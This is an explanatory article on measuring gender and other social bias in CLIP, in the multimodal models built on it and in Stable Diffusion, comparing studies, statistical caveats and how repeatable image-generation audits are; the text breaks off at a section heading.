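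For captions, the study used LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), from Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*. The researcher hides words such as "woman" and "he", then trains a classifier to guess the person's gender from the rest of the caption. A correct guess earns the classifier's confidence in it, and a wrong guess earns zero. The average is the score for a set of captions, and LIC compares two sets:

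LIC = score for the model's captions − score for human captions of the same pictures

Random guessing between two groups would score 0.25, or 25 on the scale that Hirota and colleagues use. Human captions scored about 39 in their main tests, because people write differently about pictures of men and women. The nine captioning models they tested scored between 43 and 51. To compare each model fairly with humans, they used a placeholder for any word in the human captions that the model never uses.

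| Measure | Applied to | What zero means |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of recall@5 | CLIP | Equal recall for all groups |
| MaxSkew@1000 | CLIP | Top results match the image pool |
| KL divergence of accuracy or CIDEr | Combined model | Equal performance for all groups |
| Directional bias amplification | Combined model's answers | Answers are as skewed as the correct ones |
| LIC | Combined model's captions | Captions reveal the group as much as human ones do |

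Directional bias amplification and LIC both measure bias relative to existing human data. A combined model could therefore repeat every stereotype in that data and score zero on both metrics, even if MaxSkew shows a large bias in its CLIP encoder.

### The 28 correlations

The researchers correlated the scores before and after further training for each combination of measures and social attributes, which gave 28 Spearman correlations across the ten models. Most were weak, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the combined model. If all the scores were unrelated and the 28 tests independent, there would be about an 82% chance of at least one correlation this strong. The tests aren't independent, because they share models and measures, but 0.61 is still unremarkable as the strongest of 28 correlations.

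The researchers also compared gaps that show which group a model does better on, which the KL divergence doesn't show. They plotted the difference in CLIP's recall between men and women, and between lighter- and darker-skinned people, against the same difference in question answering or captioning, and again found no clear pattern. When a CLIP model retrieved captions better for lighter-skinned people, the combined model built on it didn't reliably answer questions better for them.

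### One measure, different pictures

A simpler comparison in the same study may explain part of this result. The researchers took PHASE, a collection of web images with annotations for the people in them, and grouped the images by how the 29 CLIP models embed them. Five groups were large enough to use: watermarked photographs, sports, music, people walking, and guitars. They calculated the KL divergence of recall in each group and checked whether it ranked the 29 models in the same order as the score for the whole collection.

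| Attribute | Watermarked | Sports | Music | Walking | Guitars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Skin tone | 0.56 | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 | no result |

Only the correlations for watermarked photographs are statistically significant. For gender, the model with the fourth-lowest bias overall has the highest bias on guitar pictures. The models, task and formula are the same, so only the choice of pictures can explain the change in ranking.

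*From Global to Local* treats this as evidence that bias really differs between regions of CLIP's embedding space, but noise could also explain it. The smallest groups the researchers accepted had 100 images. If 30 of these showed women and the model's recall for them was 60%, the standard error would be about nine percentage points, which could easily reorder models with similar gaps. The correlations are also imprecise. With 29 models, a correlation of 0.29 has a 95% interval of about −0.09 to 0.59, so bias on the music pictures may track the overall score as well as bias on the watermarked ones does.

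Either explanation is a problem for the comparison before and after training. The researchers measured bias in CLIP on PHASE, COCO and FairFace, but measured bias in the combined models only on COCO pictures. If a score changes this much between two sets of pictures from one collection, we shouldn't expect a score from FairFace portraits to predict a different kind of score from COCO snapshots.

### What ten models can show

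A correlation of 0.61 across ten models has a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.90, so it is compatible with both no relationship and a nearly perfect one. An observed correlation of zero would have an interval of about −0.63 to 0.63. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study with ten models would have about a 30% chance of a significant result. An 80% chance would require about 30 models, roughly the whole suite the researchers started with.

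Together, the 28 results are good evidence against a strong and general relationship between CLIP scores and later scores. If every CLIP score had a correlation of 0.8 with every later score, most of the estimates would have been high, and they weren't. But all 28 results come from the same ten models, so an unrepresentative selection would affect them all. With so few models, a moderate relationship between particular measures could also easily go unnoticed.

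The selection may also have lowered the correlations, an effect called range restriction. For example, height predicts success in basketball fairly well among all adults, but less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. By the standard formula, if two scores correlate at 0.6 and a researcher picks models with only half the usual spread on one of those scores, the expected correlation falls to about 0.35.

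Picking models of similar accuracy narrows the spread of bias only if accuracy and bias are related. In the 131 CLIP-type models that Ghate and colleagues tested, they were related for some association tests, though much less for social groups than for flowers or weapons. The researchers who picked the models also looked for varied bias scores within the accuracy band. Matching the models on accuracy may therefore have restricted the range of bias scores, but probably not severely. It was also useful, because otherwise differences in general ability could have produced correlations that had nothing to do with bias.

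Unreliable scores are likely a bigger problem. A standard formula gives the size of their effect on a correlation:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If two measures have a true correlation of 0.6 and each has a reliability of 0.5, we'd expect to observe a correlation of 0.3. *From Global to Local* doesn't report reliabilities, but other studies suggest they could be low. When Wang and Russakovsky retrained three image classifiers five times each, the ranking by accuracy stayed the same, but the confidence intervals for bias amplification overlapped, so they couldn't tell which classifier was the fairest.

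The evidence on LIC is mixed. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) recalculated LIC for 13 captioning models with six types of classifier. For gender, the standard deviation across classifiers was larger than the mean score in 12 of the 13 models. This comparison overstates how much the classifiers disagree, because LIC is a difference that can be close to zero, and even a small spread is large compared with a mean near zero.

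The ranking of models can be much more stable than their scores. In Hirota and colleagues' results, the two classifiers whose scores differ most still rank the nine captioning models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. But these nine models differ widely in design and quality. The ten combined models share a language model and all their additional training, so the true differences between them may be much smaller. If so, the same amount of noise would change their ranking far more.

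The later measures may also disagree with each other. Hirota and colleagues report both LIC and the rate at which captions get a person's gender wrong. Across their nine models, the correlation between the two is −0.60, so models with fewer gender errors tended to have more bias by LIC. For example, after Equalizer was given extra training to base gender words on the person rather than the surroundings, its error rate fell from 12.9% to 7.7%, but its LIC rose from 7.2 to 11.8. With so few models, the correlation is again very uncertain. But if two measures of bias in captions rank models in nearly opposite orders, no score for CLIP can predict both.

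Based on this study, a developer who follows this recipe and is choosing among CLIP models of similar accuracy has no good reason to expect the one with the lowest bias score to produce the fairest combined model. But the study doesn't show that bias in CLIP is harmless. The correlation could be zero even if all ten CLIP models had learned the same stereotype from the web and passed it on in full.

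### Do the models become alike?

To explain the weak correlations, the researchers argue that training makes the ten models nearly identical, because every connector has to translate into the embedding space of the same frozen language model. The remaining differences in bias would then be mostly random.

To test this, they measured how similar each model's representations of the two images are for every pair of images in PHASE. They then compared the models' lists of similarities, again using the cosine. The average cosine between models rose from 0.940 for the original CLIP embeddings to 0.994 for the connectors' outputs, and the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003, with every pair of models becoming more alike.

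These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the cosine of two lists of positive numbers is almost always high. For example, three images form three pairs. If one model gives the pairs similarities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and another gives 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the models rank the pairs in opposite orders, yet the cosine between the lists is 0.995. A rise from 0.940 to 0.994 could therefore mean that the models came to agree on which images are alike, or only that each connector places all images close together. An ordinary correlation between the lists would distinguish these cases, and a comparison with untrained connectors would show how much of the change is due to training.

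Even if the models really converge, their biases may still differ. Most of the variation between images concerns what they depict, such as guitars or beaches, so two models could agree on almost all of it and still differ in how they treat men and women. But if the explanation is correct, the absence of a correlation isn't a statistical accident, and differences between CLIP models would matter little once developers have trained them for the same language model.

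The language model may also add its own bias. Hirota and colleagues covered up the people in the pictures, along with the object most closely linked to gender, and had two models caption the rest. The captions still scored 37 and 39, compared with 44 and 49 for the full pictures and 25 for guessing. The researchers conclude that language models are a major source of gender bias, though the rest of the scene may also have given clues. All ten models in *From Global to Local* use the same language model, Phi-3, which could add a great deal of bias to all of them without affecting the correlation with CLIP's scores.

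### Gender-neutral training in LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP

An earlier study also did not find a link between bias before and after further training. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) tested LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, three families of models that process a picture and a sentence together. They measured bias by hiding the gendered words in captions such as "A woman walking her dog" and having the models fill them in from the picture and the remaining words. They then trained the models further on tasks such as question answering and measured bias again.

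Cabello and colleagues also gave each model one more round of its original kind of training, with captions in which neutral words such as "person" increasingly replaced "woman" and "man". In the smaller LXMERT model, this moved bias amplification on COCO captions from −0.036 to −0.001. A negative score means that the model's guesses are less stereotyped than the data, so the training moved them closer to the data's level of stereotyping. This result is harder to interpret because the scoring always accepts a neutral word as correct, and the new training taught the models to use neutral words.

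After the models had learned to answer questions, the effect was no longer visible. For questions about men, the smaller LXMERT averaged −0.031 without the neutral training and −0.030 with it, a difference well within the variation between random seeds. In other models the bias went up or down depending on the task and the group. Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias before further training and bias after it are independent.

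That is a strong conclusion to draw from a handful of models, most of them trained only once per task. The two measurements also concern different errors. The first measures how much objects in the scene affect the model's choice of a gender word, and the second measures how much gender affects its answer about the scene. A model could be prone to one error and not the other, so the lack of a link doesn't show that either kind of bias disappears during training.

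Cabello and colleagues did find that neutral training narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups, mainly on the question-answering test VQAv2. They grouped its questions by whether the wording was male, female or neutral. The gap is the difference in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

| Model | Male wording | Female wording | Neutral wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
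| Smaller LXMERT, original | 77.5 | 76.3 | 72.7 | 4.8 |
| Smaller LXMERT, neutral training | 79.6 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 1.5 |
| Larger LXMERT, original | 68.4 | 66.5 | 62.4 | 6.0 |
| Larger LXMERT, neutral training | 70.3 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 2.4 |

The improvement comes almost entirely from questions with neutral wording. The difference between male and female wording grew slightly, from 1.2 to 1.5 points in the smaller model and from 1.9 to 2.4 in the larger one. Extra training on words like "person" is probably enough to explain the improvement, so the result is weak evidence that the models became fairer to women.

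The gaps on VQAv2 in ALBEF and BLIP started small and hardly changed. On GQA, another question-answering test, the gap grew in LXMERT and BLIP but shrank in ALBEF. A narrower gap isn't always an improvement. On image search, the larger LXMERT's gap fell from 8.2 to 5.0 points, but its accuracy fell for all three groups.

### Why an intervention can work without a correlation

Suppose that neutral training raises accuracy on neutrally worded questions by six points in every model. The intervention works, but all the models improve equally, so their order stays the same, and a bias score that didn't predict the gaps before still doesn't. The correlation depends on whether models with higher bias scores also have larger gaps, while the intervention shows what happens to a model when researchers change it. For the same reason, a successful intervention doesn't validate the bias score taken before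 further training. The training may have narrowed the gap without changing what the score measures, for example by giving the model more practice with neutral words.

Researchers can also deliberately make models differ much more than ordinary models do. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023), Wang and Russakovsky trained one image classifier to recognise gender, and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then retrained all four on 1,024 celebrity portraits to recognise 11 other attributes, and compared how often each classifier wrongly reported those attributes in women and in men. For four attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes, the gender classifier had a larger gap between women and men than any of the others. For the other seven, the earlier gender training made no difference. Bias from earlier training can therefore carry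 over, but even an extreme difference in that training often had no effect.

The effect also faded with more data, and the starting point stopped mattering after about 512 portraits for earrings and about 4,000 for bags under the eyes. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that whether a model keeps its associations between objects and gender depends on how it was trained and on the new dataset. The study compared the associations within each of six vision models, including one CLIP model, and found that larger new datasets were more likely to introduce their own biased associations.

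The TinyLLaVA recipe uses 558,000 images in its first stage alone, so on this evidence we might expect little of the difference between CLIP models to remain. But the comparison is loose, because Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer of their classifiers, so new data could overwrite old associations. In TinyLLaVA the CLIP encoder stays frozen, and only the connector can compensate for what the encoder has learned.

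## Stable Diffusion: training data, encoder and generated images

CLIP's text encoder is also part of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. CLIP's training data is private, but Stable Diffusion was trained on a public dataset, so researchers can look for bias in its training images, its encoder and the images it generates. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, examined all three for version 1.5 and found gender bias in each. The three results are hard to compare, so they may not mean that the probes agree.

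### Three measurements of one system

The training pictures come from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images from the web. Friedrich and colleagues wrote prompts such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter" for more than 150 occupations and kept the 1.83 million pictures that CLIP scored as similar enough to one of the prompts. A classifier labelled each person as female or male, and the share labelled female was the occupation's score. They then generated 250 pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion and scored them the same way.

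The encoder was tested with iEAT, the association test in which all the items are pictures. A positive d means the first group is closer to the first concept.

| Groups | Concepts | Photographs per group | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | Science, arts | 40 | 0.003 | 0.63 |
| Men, women | Engineering, caregiving | 40 | 0.005 | 0.57 |
| Men, women | Career, family | 40 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| White men, Black women | Science, arts | 3 | 0.05 | 1.48 |
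| White men, Black women | Engineering, caregiving | 3 | 0.05 | 1.57 |
| White men, Black women | Career, family | 3 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude from the last three rows that skin colour amplifies gender bias in CLIP. Three photographs per group are far too few to show this. There are only 20 ways to divide six photographs into two equal sets, so p can't fall below 0.05. With random labels, d would typically differ from zero by about 0.8 or 0.9, compared with about 0.2 for 40 photographs per group. The groups compared also differ in both race and gender, so without White women and Black men we can't tell which of the two matters.

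iEAT tests CLIP's image encoder, but Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. CLIP's training aligns the two encoders, so they probably share many associations, but the study didn't check this.

Comparing the training pictures with the generated ones is more informative, because both have a score for every occupation. Friedrich and colleagues counted a bias as amplified if the generated pictures were further from an even split than the training pictures, and as reflected if the two were within four percentage points. Stable Diffusion amplified the bias for 56% of occupations, reflected it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. With 250 pictures, the share of women has a standard error of up to three percentage points, so chance alone could move roughly one in five unchanged occupations out of the "reflected" category. But chance can't easily explain why amplification was so much more common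 than reduction.

The count includes some odd cases. Teachers were nearly balanced in the training pictures but not in the generated ones. "Aide" counts as a reduction because the generated pictures were closer to an even split than the training ones, even though they leaned towards the other gender.

### Why bias at all three points is weak evidence

The encoder test gives one number per pair of concepts, three in all for gender, while the audit gives one per occupation, about 150. These numbers can't be paired, so we can't calculate a correlation between them. We can only compare the direction of the bias, which follows the familiar stereotype in both. The encoder places men closer to science and engineering, and the training pictures for those fields show fewer women.

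Almost any probe that picks up something from web data would find that direction. Two anxiety questionnaires may both show higher anxiety among students before an exam than on holiday, and still give high scores to completely different students.

An association test on generated pictures allows a slightly closer comparison. In *T2IAT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pictures from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a child studying astronomy", then from versions with male and female words. The score is how much closer the neutral pictures are to the male versions than to the female ones. For careers and family, the effect size was 0.64, close to the 0.58 that Friedrich and colleagues found in the encoder. For science and arts, it was only 0.19 and not significant, against 0.63 in the encoder. The effects therefore had the same direction in both studies,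 but were similar in size only for careers and family. The two studies used different models and pictures, and two pairs of concepts are too few to conclude much from.

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) tests whether a neutral prompt is closer to its masculine or its feminine version at each stage of generation. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, neutral prompts were on average closer to the masculine version in the text embedding, during denoising and in the finished pictures. The study concludes that the bias originates in the text embedding. That is plausible, but the results are again averages, so the prompts that lean most towards men in the embedding may not be the ones that lean most towards men in the pictures.

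Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, measured gender bias in both the text embedding and the generated images for 146 professions. For the embedding, they compared, for example, how close "nurse" is to "nurse, man" and to "nurse, woman". For the images, they calculated the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's output for each profession. They describe the correlation between the two measures as mild. Another CLIP model classified the pictures as showing men or women, so some of this correlation may be shared method variance.

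### Captions that state a person's gender

Stable Diffusion appears to exaggerate the bias in its training data, which is puzzling because a model that learns to reproduce its data might be expected to copy the bias at the same level. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) attributes much of the exaggeration to mismatched comparisons between the training data and the generated images.

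They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each occupation they took 500 training pictures whose captions mention it, and generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts. Amplification is the change in distance from an even split:

amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

Amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 12.1 percentage points, excluding occupations that leaned in opposite directions in the training data and the generated images.

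About 60% of the training captions state the person's gender, but the prompts never do. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions state gender for 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% of those of male mechanics. A prompt like "A photo of the face of a mechanic" resembles the captions that leave gender out, and those mostly accompany pictures of men.

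In the published figures for mechanics, 88 of the 500 training pictures (17.6%) show women. With that prompt, 6.4% of the pictures from version 1.5 show women, so amplification is 43.6 − 32.4 = 11.2 points. If we remove the captions that state gender, about 28 women and 288 men remain in the training pictures, and the share of women falls to 8.9%. Amplification then falls by more than three quarters, to 43.6 − 41.1 = 2.5 points, even though the generated pictures are the same.

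Seshadri and colleagues also tried selecting the captions worded most like the prompts, which removes other mismatches. For example, "president" in a caption often means the head of a company or club, but Stable Diffusion usually draws a head of state.

| Training captions used for the comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only those that don't state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
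| Only those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 3.59 |

With the training captions as prompts, amplification in version 1.4 fell to 0.68 points. That test is partly too easy, because some captions, such as "smiling young female mechanic", specify the person's gender. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

Some amplification therefore remains, and its size depends on the prompt. With both restrictions, it was 1.55 points in version 1.5 for "A photo of the face of" and 7.29 points for "A portrait photo of". Someone who types a short prompt gets pictures that are about 12 points more skewed than the training pictures for that occupation, but 3.6 points is a better estimate of how much the model itself adds.

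The 56% found by Friedrich and colleagues needs the same caution, although they chose training pictures by their similarity to the prompt rather than by caption. If CLIP scores pictures of male firefighters as more similar to "firefighter", the search will return too few women, which makes the training data look more skewed and the amplification look smaller. They set a low similarity threshold to limit this. Searching captions instead misses pictures of firefighters whose captions don't use the word.

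Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, call the evidence on amplification inconclusive and test for it without prompts. They trained image generators on labelled collections of celebrity portraits and fashion photographs, then compared how common each attribute was in the training data and in the generated images. In the portraits, the average shift fell to 0.7 points for clear-cut attributes and 3.3 points for attributes that are matters of degree. Many pictures lie close to the classifier's dividing line for the second kind, so a small change in the pictures can flip many labels. The result suggests that image generators don't inevitably exaggerate what is common in their data, though most of the attributes had nothing to do with social groups.

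The settings used to generate the pictures also affect the bias. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of men among the lawyers Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicted rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of denoising steps increased. That rise is almost as large as the four-point margin that Friedrich and colleagues allowed, and it cut the share of women by about three-quarters. In smaller models trained on faces and coloured digits, the same model could reduce or amplify the bias in its data, depending on how strongly the settings made it follow the prompt. Amplification therefore depends on the prompts and settings as well as the model.

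### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Until recently, researchers could only examine samples of the training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, from October 2025, labels people across all of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset than LAION-5B. Some links had died, but the researchers recovered about 376 million pictures with their captions. An object detector found 277 million people in them, 200 million of whom appeared large enough to label.

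The researchers had three vision-language models label the gender of 3 million of these people. They then trained a classifier for the rest on 100,000 of the labelled cases, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models. The classifier's options are female, male, mixed and unclear. It was 97% accurate on held-out cases from the same set, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had mostly chosen cases where the models agreed, which excluded most of the difficult pictures. On two other datasets with human labels, it was 95% and 90% accurate. All the labels are based on people's appearance, which may not match their gender identity.

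The researchers then took 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each one, they found the captions that contain the word and calculated the share of women among the pictures that show only women or only men. They compared this share with two bias scores:

- For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the score was how much closer the word lies to pictures of women than to pictures of men.
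- For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, the score was the share of women among up to 100 generated pictures of a single person.

The correlation with the training data was 0.75 to 0.84 for a CLIP model, depending on which pictures represented women and men, and 0.80 for both versions of Stable Diffusion. The squared correlation, R², is the share of the variation between categories that a straight line can predict. R² was 57% to 71% for CLIP and 63% to 64% for Stable Diffusion, which the study summarises as 60–70% of gender bias. The researchers couldn't reach a conclusion about race because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't White.

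An R² of 64% means that bias in the data explains 64% of the variation in the model's bias across categories, not that 64% of the bias comes from the data. Suppose a model doubled every category's distance from an even split, so that 45% women became 40% and 30% became 10%. R² would be 1, even though the model amplified every bias. The high correlation is therefore compatible with the amplification that Friedrich and colleagues found. The study also suggests that Stable Diffusion may push shares towards the extremes. Some of that effect may again come from the captions, since the comparison includes captions that state gender.

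The pattern is also much weaker within narrow sets of words. The correlation between the data and CLIP was positive but low for 59 crime words and 42 personality traits. The study attributes this to the small number of words, but a small sample makes estimates less precise without necessarily lowering them. Range restriction is a likelier reason, because nearly all the crime words are associated more with men in both the data and the model, which leaves little variation to predict.

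### Does a common cause mean the probes measure one thing?

The annotation study scored CLIP and Stable Diffusion on the same kind of categories, but doesn't report how the two sets of scores correlate with each other. We can work out limits. If two scores correlate with a third at r₁ and r₂, their own correlation must lie within this range:

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If both correlations are 0.80 and cover the same categories, the correlation between an association test on CLIP and a generation audit of Stable Diffusion must lie between 0.28 and 1 (0.64 ± 0.36). The two should therefore agree at least somewhat about which categories lean towards women. If they have only the training data in common, we'd expect a correlation of about 0.64. This is better evidence of agreement than finding bias in the training data, the encoder and the generated images, because it covers thousands of categories.

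The CLIP models in this comparison were trained on LAION-400M, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses an encoder that OpenAI trained on private data. Since Stable Diffusion doesn't contain any of these CLIP models, the obvious explanation for their agreement is that they learned from similar web data.

There is a good argument that convergent validity requires such a common cause. Anxiety can cause both a high questionnaire score and a clinician's impression that a patient is anxious. Similarly, the pairing of women with nursing in web data could cause both CLIP's association and Stable Diffusion's pictures, and each score would be an imperfect measure of that pairing.

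But two scores can both follow the training data while reflecting different properties of the models. Among children aged 4 to 12, for example, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Height still isn't a measure of vocabulary, and a reading programme could improve a child's vocabulary without making the child taller.

One test is to remove the part of each score that the data predicts and correlate what is left. This would show whether words that lean further towards men in CLIP than the data predicts, as "sailor" might, also do so in Stable Diffusion's pictures. A correlation near zero would mean that the data accounts for the agreement, while a clearly positive one would mean that the scores share something else, possibly a real feature of both models or just the same errors in labelling gender.

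Changing one part of a system at a time is a more direct test. Kuchlous and colleagues trained a small image generator on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of men and women in each category. The text embeddings, however, placed "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". The trained model produced women in 59.6% of its usable pictures of nurses and men in 55.4% of its usable pictures of philosophers. The researchers conclude that biased embeddings alone can cause biased pictures.

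The evidence for that is weak. Of 170 pictures each of nurses and philosophers, only 109 of the nurses and 130 of the philosophers were clear enough to use. With samples that small, an unbiased model would produce a gender split at least as uneven as the one observed about 5% of the time for nurses and over 20% of the time for philosophers. The reviewers also discarded pictures in which they couldn't identify the gender, which could have shifted the balance in either direction.

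Friedrich and colleagues provide a clearer case with Fair Diffusion, a method for reducing bias that steers each picture towards a woman or a man at random while Stable Diffusion generates it. This brought the typical share of women to between 46% and 54%, both for occupations that lean towards men in the training pictures and for those that lean towards women. The method doesn't alter the training data or the encoder, so an association test on the encoder would give the same score as before, even though the audit of generated pictures shows that most of the gender imbalance has gone. The web data can make the two scores agree only until someone intervenes in one part of the system, which is when developers most need to know whether a probe still predicts what users will see.

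## How repeatable image-generation audits are

Even for the same generator, the measured share of women in pictures of mechanics can change with the random seeds, the wording of the prompt, the model that labels the pictures and the formula that turns labels into a score. An audit whose results vary a lot for these reasons can't correlate closely with another probe. *IMPLICIT-Bench* tests most of these influences on one set of prompts.

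### What the generators draw by default

The benchmark has 1,831 scenes with three prompts each. The first prompt is neutral, such as "A mover helping with relocation". The second adds a stereotypical attribute, in this case that the mover is a man, and the third adds an anti-stereotypical one, that the mover is a woman. The stereotypes come from two collections of sentence pairs for testing language models and cover 11 types of bias, including gender, race, religion and profession. A language model turned the pairs into scenes. Qwen-Image, an open image generator, then generated images for every prompt with three random seeds.

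Two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly each picture shows the stereotype. The lean score compares the ratings of the three pictures from one seed:

lean = |neutral − anti-stereotype| − |neutral − stereotype|

If the stereotypical picture gets a 5, the anti-stereotypical one a 1 and the neutral one a 4, the neutral picture is 3 points from the anti-stereotypical one and 1 point from the stereotypical one. The lean is 3 − 1 = 2, so the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype. A lean of zero means it is equally close to both.

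The researchers started with 4,705 scenes and kept those that leaned towards the stereotype on average according to at least one judge. The results therefore describe scenes in which Qwen-Image already seemed to have a stereotyped default. Qwen3-VL rated only about a third of the original scenes as leaning towards the stereotype.

For the main results, the judge, Qwen3-VL, chose which of the two attributes a picture showed, or neither, without knowing which was the stereotype. It found the stereotype in 52.5% of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures and the opposite in 5.4%. The stereotype also affected how well Qwen-Image followed explicit requests. In scenes where all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for it but only 54% of requests for the opposite. When asked for a woman mover, Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled picture. The gap was about the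 same on new seeds (98% against 52%) and larger in Stable Diffusion 3 (96% against 38%).

### How many seeds an audit needs

Across scenes, the leans from two single seeds correlate at 0.62. Averaging over more seeds makes the score more reliable, because the random differences between pictures partly cancel out while the scene's own lean remains. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how reliable a longer questionnaire would be, gives the size of the improvement. If r is the correlation between two single seeds and k is the number of seeds in the average:

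reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three seeds, the reliability is 3 × 0.62 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.62), or 0.83. Five seeds would give 0.89 and six would give 0.91, so an auditor who wants a reliability of at least 0.9 needs six seeds.

Six may be too few for the benchmark itself. The correlation of 0.62 appears to come from a sample of 300 scenes the researchers had kept and 300 they had rejected. These two groups have very different leans, which raises the correlation, so it is probably lower among the kept scenes alone.

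An audit that selects prompts because a generator's pictures looked biased will exaggerate the bias if it also uses those pictures to measure it. In this sample, Qwen3-VL rated 87% of the selected scenes as leaning towards the stereotype on the seeds used for selection, but only 61% on new seeds. The average lean fell from 1.73 to 1.20. Some scenes had been selected only because their first pictures happened to be stereotypical.

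The reliability of 0.83 is for the order of scenes within one generator. An average over all the scenes is much more stable. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, the share of positive leans was 68%, 73% and 74% on the three original seeds. With Gemma-4, it was between 48% and 50%. Changing the judge moved the share by more than 20 percentage points, compared with at most six for changing the seed.

Using more seeds also can't correct for the choice of scene. In a separate test, Stable Diffusion 3 generated images of 246 subjects in their original scene, in a second scene and from a bare template such as "a photo of a mover". The leans in the original scene and the template differed about twice as much as chance would predict (a mean squared difference of 0.198 against 0.095), partly because many supposedly neutral scenes contain cues. A language model found no cue to either attribute in 98% of the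 templates, but in only 37% of the original scenes. Even in the scenes without cues, the difference was well above chance (0.167 against 0.097). Two audits of the same generator could therefore disagree about movers because one uses templates and the other uses scenes.

### Pictures the generator refuses to draw

The researchers also gave the neutral prompts to three other generators. Two judges rated how stereotypical the pictures were, from 0 to 5. The last two columns cover 297 scenes that every generator drew at least once.

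| Generator | Requests fulfilled | Qwen3-VL, all scenes | Qwen3-VL, 297 scenes | InternVL3, 297 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.7% | 3.49 | 3.29 | 1.68 |
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 3.39 | 3.22 | 1.65 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 100% | 3.22 | 3.11 | 1.36 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 78.8% | 3.16 | 2.87 | 1.53 |

Google's Nano Banana 2 has the lowest average score over all scenes, but it returned no picture for 21% of the requests, including 44% of those about race. Its average would be 2.49 if every missing picture had scored 0, and 3.55, the highest of the four, if every one had scored 5. So we can't tell from the average alone whether Nano Banana 2 is the least or the most stereotyped of these generators.

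On the 297 shared scenes, it still scores lowest according to Qwen3-VL, which suggests that refusals don't fully explain its result. But those scenes leave out the 245 that it refused on all three seeds. *IMPLICIT-Bench* recommends reporting the refusal rate for each type of bias next to the score. Otherwise a developer could improve a generator's score just by making it refuse the prompts that lead to its most stereotyped images.

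### How far automatic judges agree

Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL, answered the same question about Qwen-Image's pictures and gave the same label to 77% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.64 when calculated from the published counts.

The two judges assigned opposite attributes to only 0.8% of the pictures. In 86% of their disagreements, Qwen3-VL detected an attribute and GPT-5.4 detected neither. GPT-5.4 therefore labeled 37.0% of neutral pictures as stereotypical, compared with 52.5% for Qwen3-VL. But it also labeled fewer as anti-stereotypical, so the ratio of stereotypical to anti-stereotypical pictures is about ten to one with either judge. These two judges give the same direction of bias but different percentages, so percentages from audits with different judges aren't comparable.

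InternVL3, a third judge, ranks the four generators in the same order as Qwen3-VL, except that the bottom two are reversed. The Spearman correlation is 0.80, but with only four generators, a random order would match at least this well one time in six. InternVL3 may also be a worse judge. Its ratings correlated at 0.46 with those of 12 human raters, compared with 0.76 for Qwen3-VL and 0.78 for Gemma-4.

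Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, tested judges on pictures without people. They gave five image generators prompts such as "a car" and "a car for women", and had a vision-language model record features such as colour and body type. The bias score measures how much the mix of features changes when the prompt names a group. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B) scored nine groups for each of three combinations of generator and object. Correlations between pairs of judges were 0.855 to 0.895 over all 27 scores. They were 0.92 to 0.97 for cars and backpacks, but only 0.77 to 0.82 for cups.

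This may not carry over to audits of people, because the colour of a laptop is easier to see than many social attributes. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, the judges' ratings correlated at 0.84 with human ratings for race, gender, profession and age, but at only 0.51 and 0.60 for the other types of bias.

### Errors that judges share

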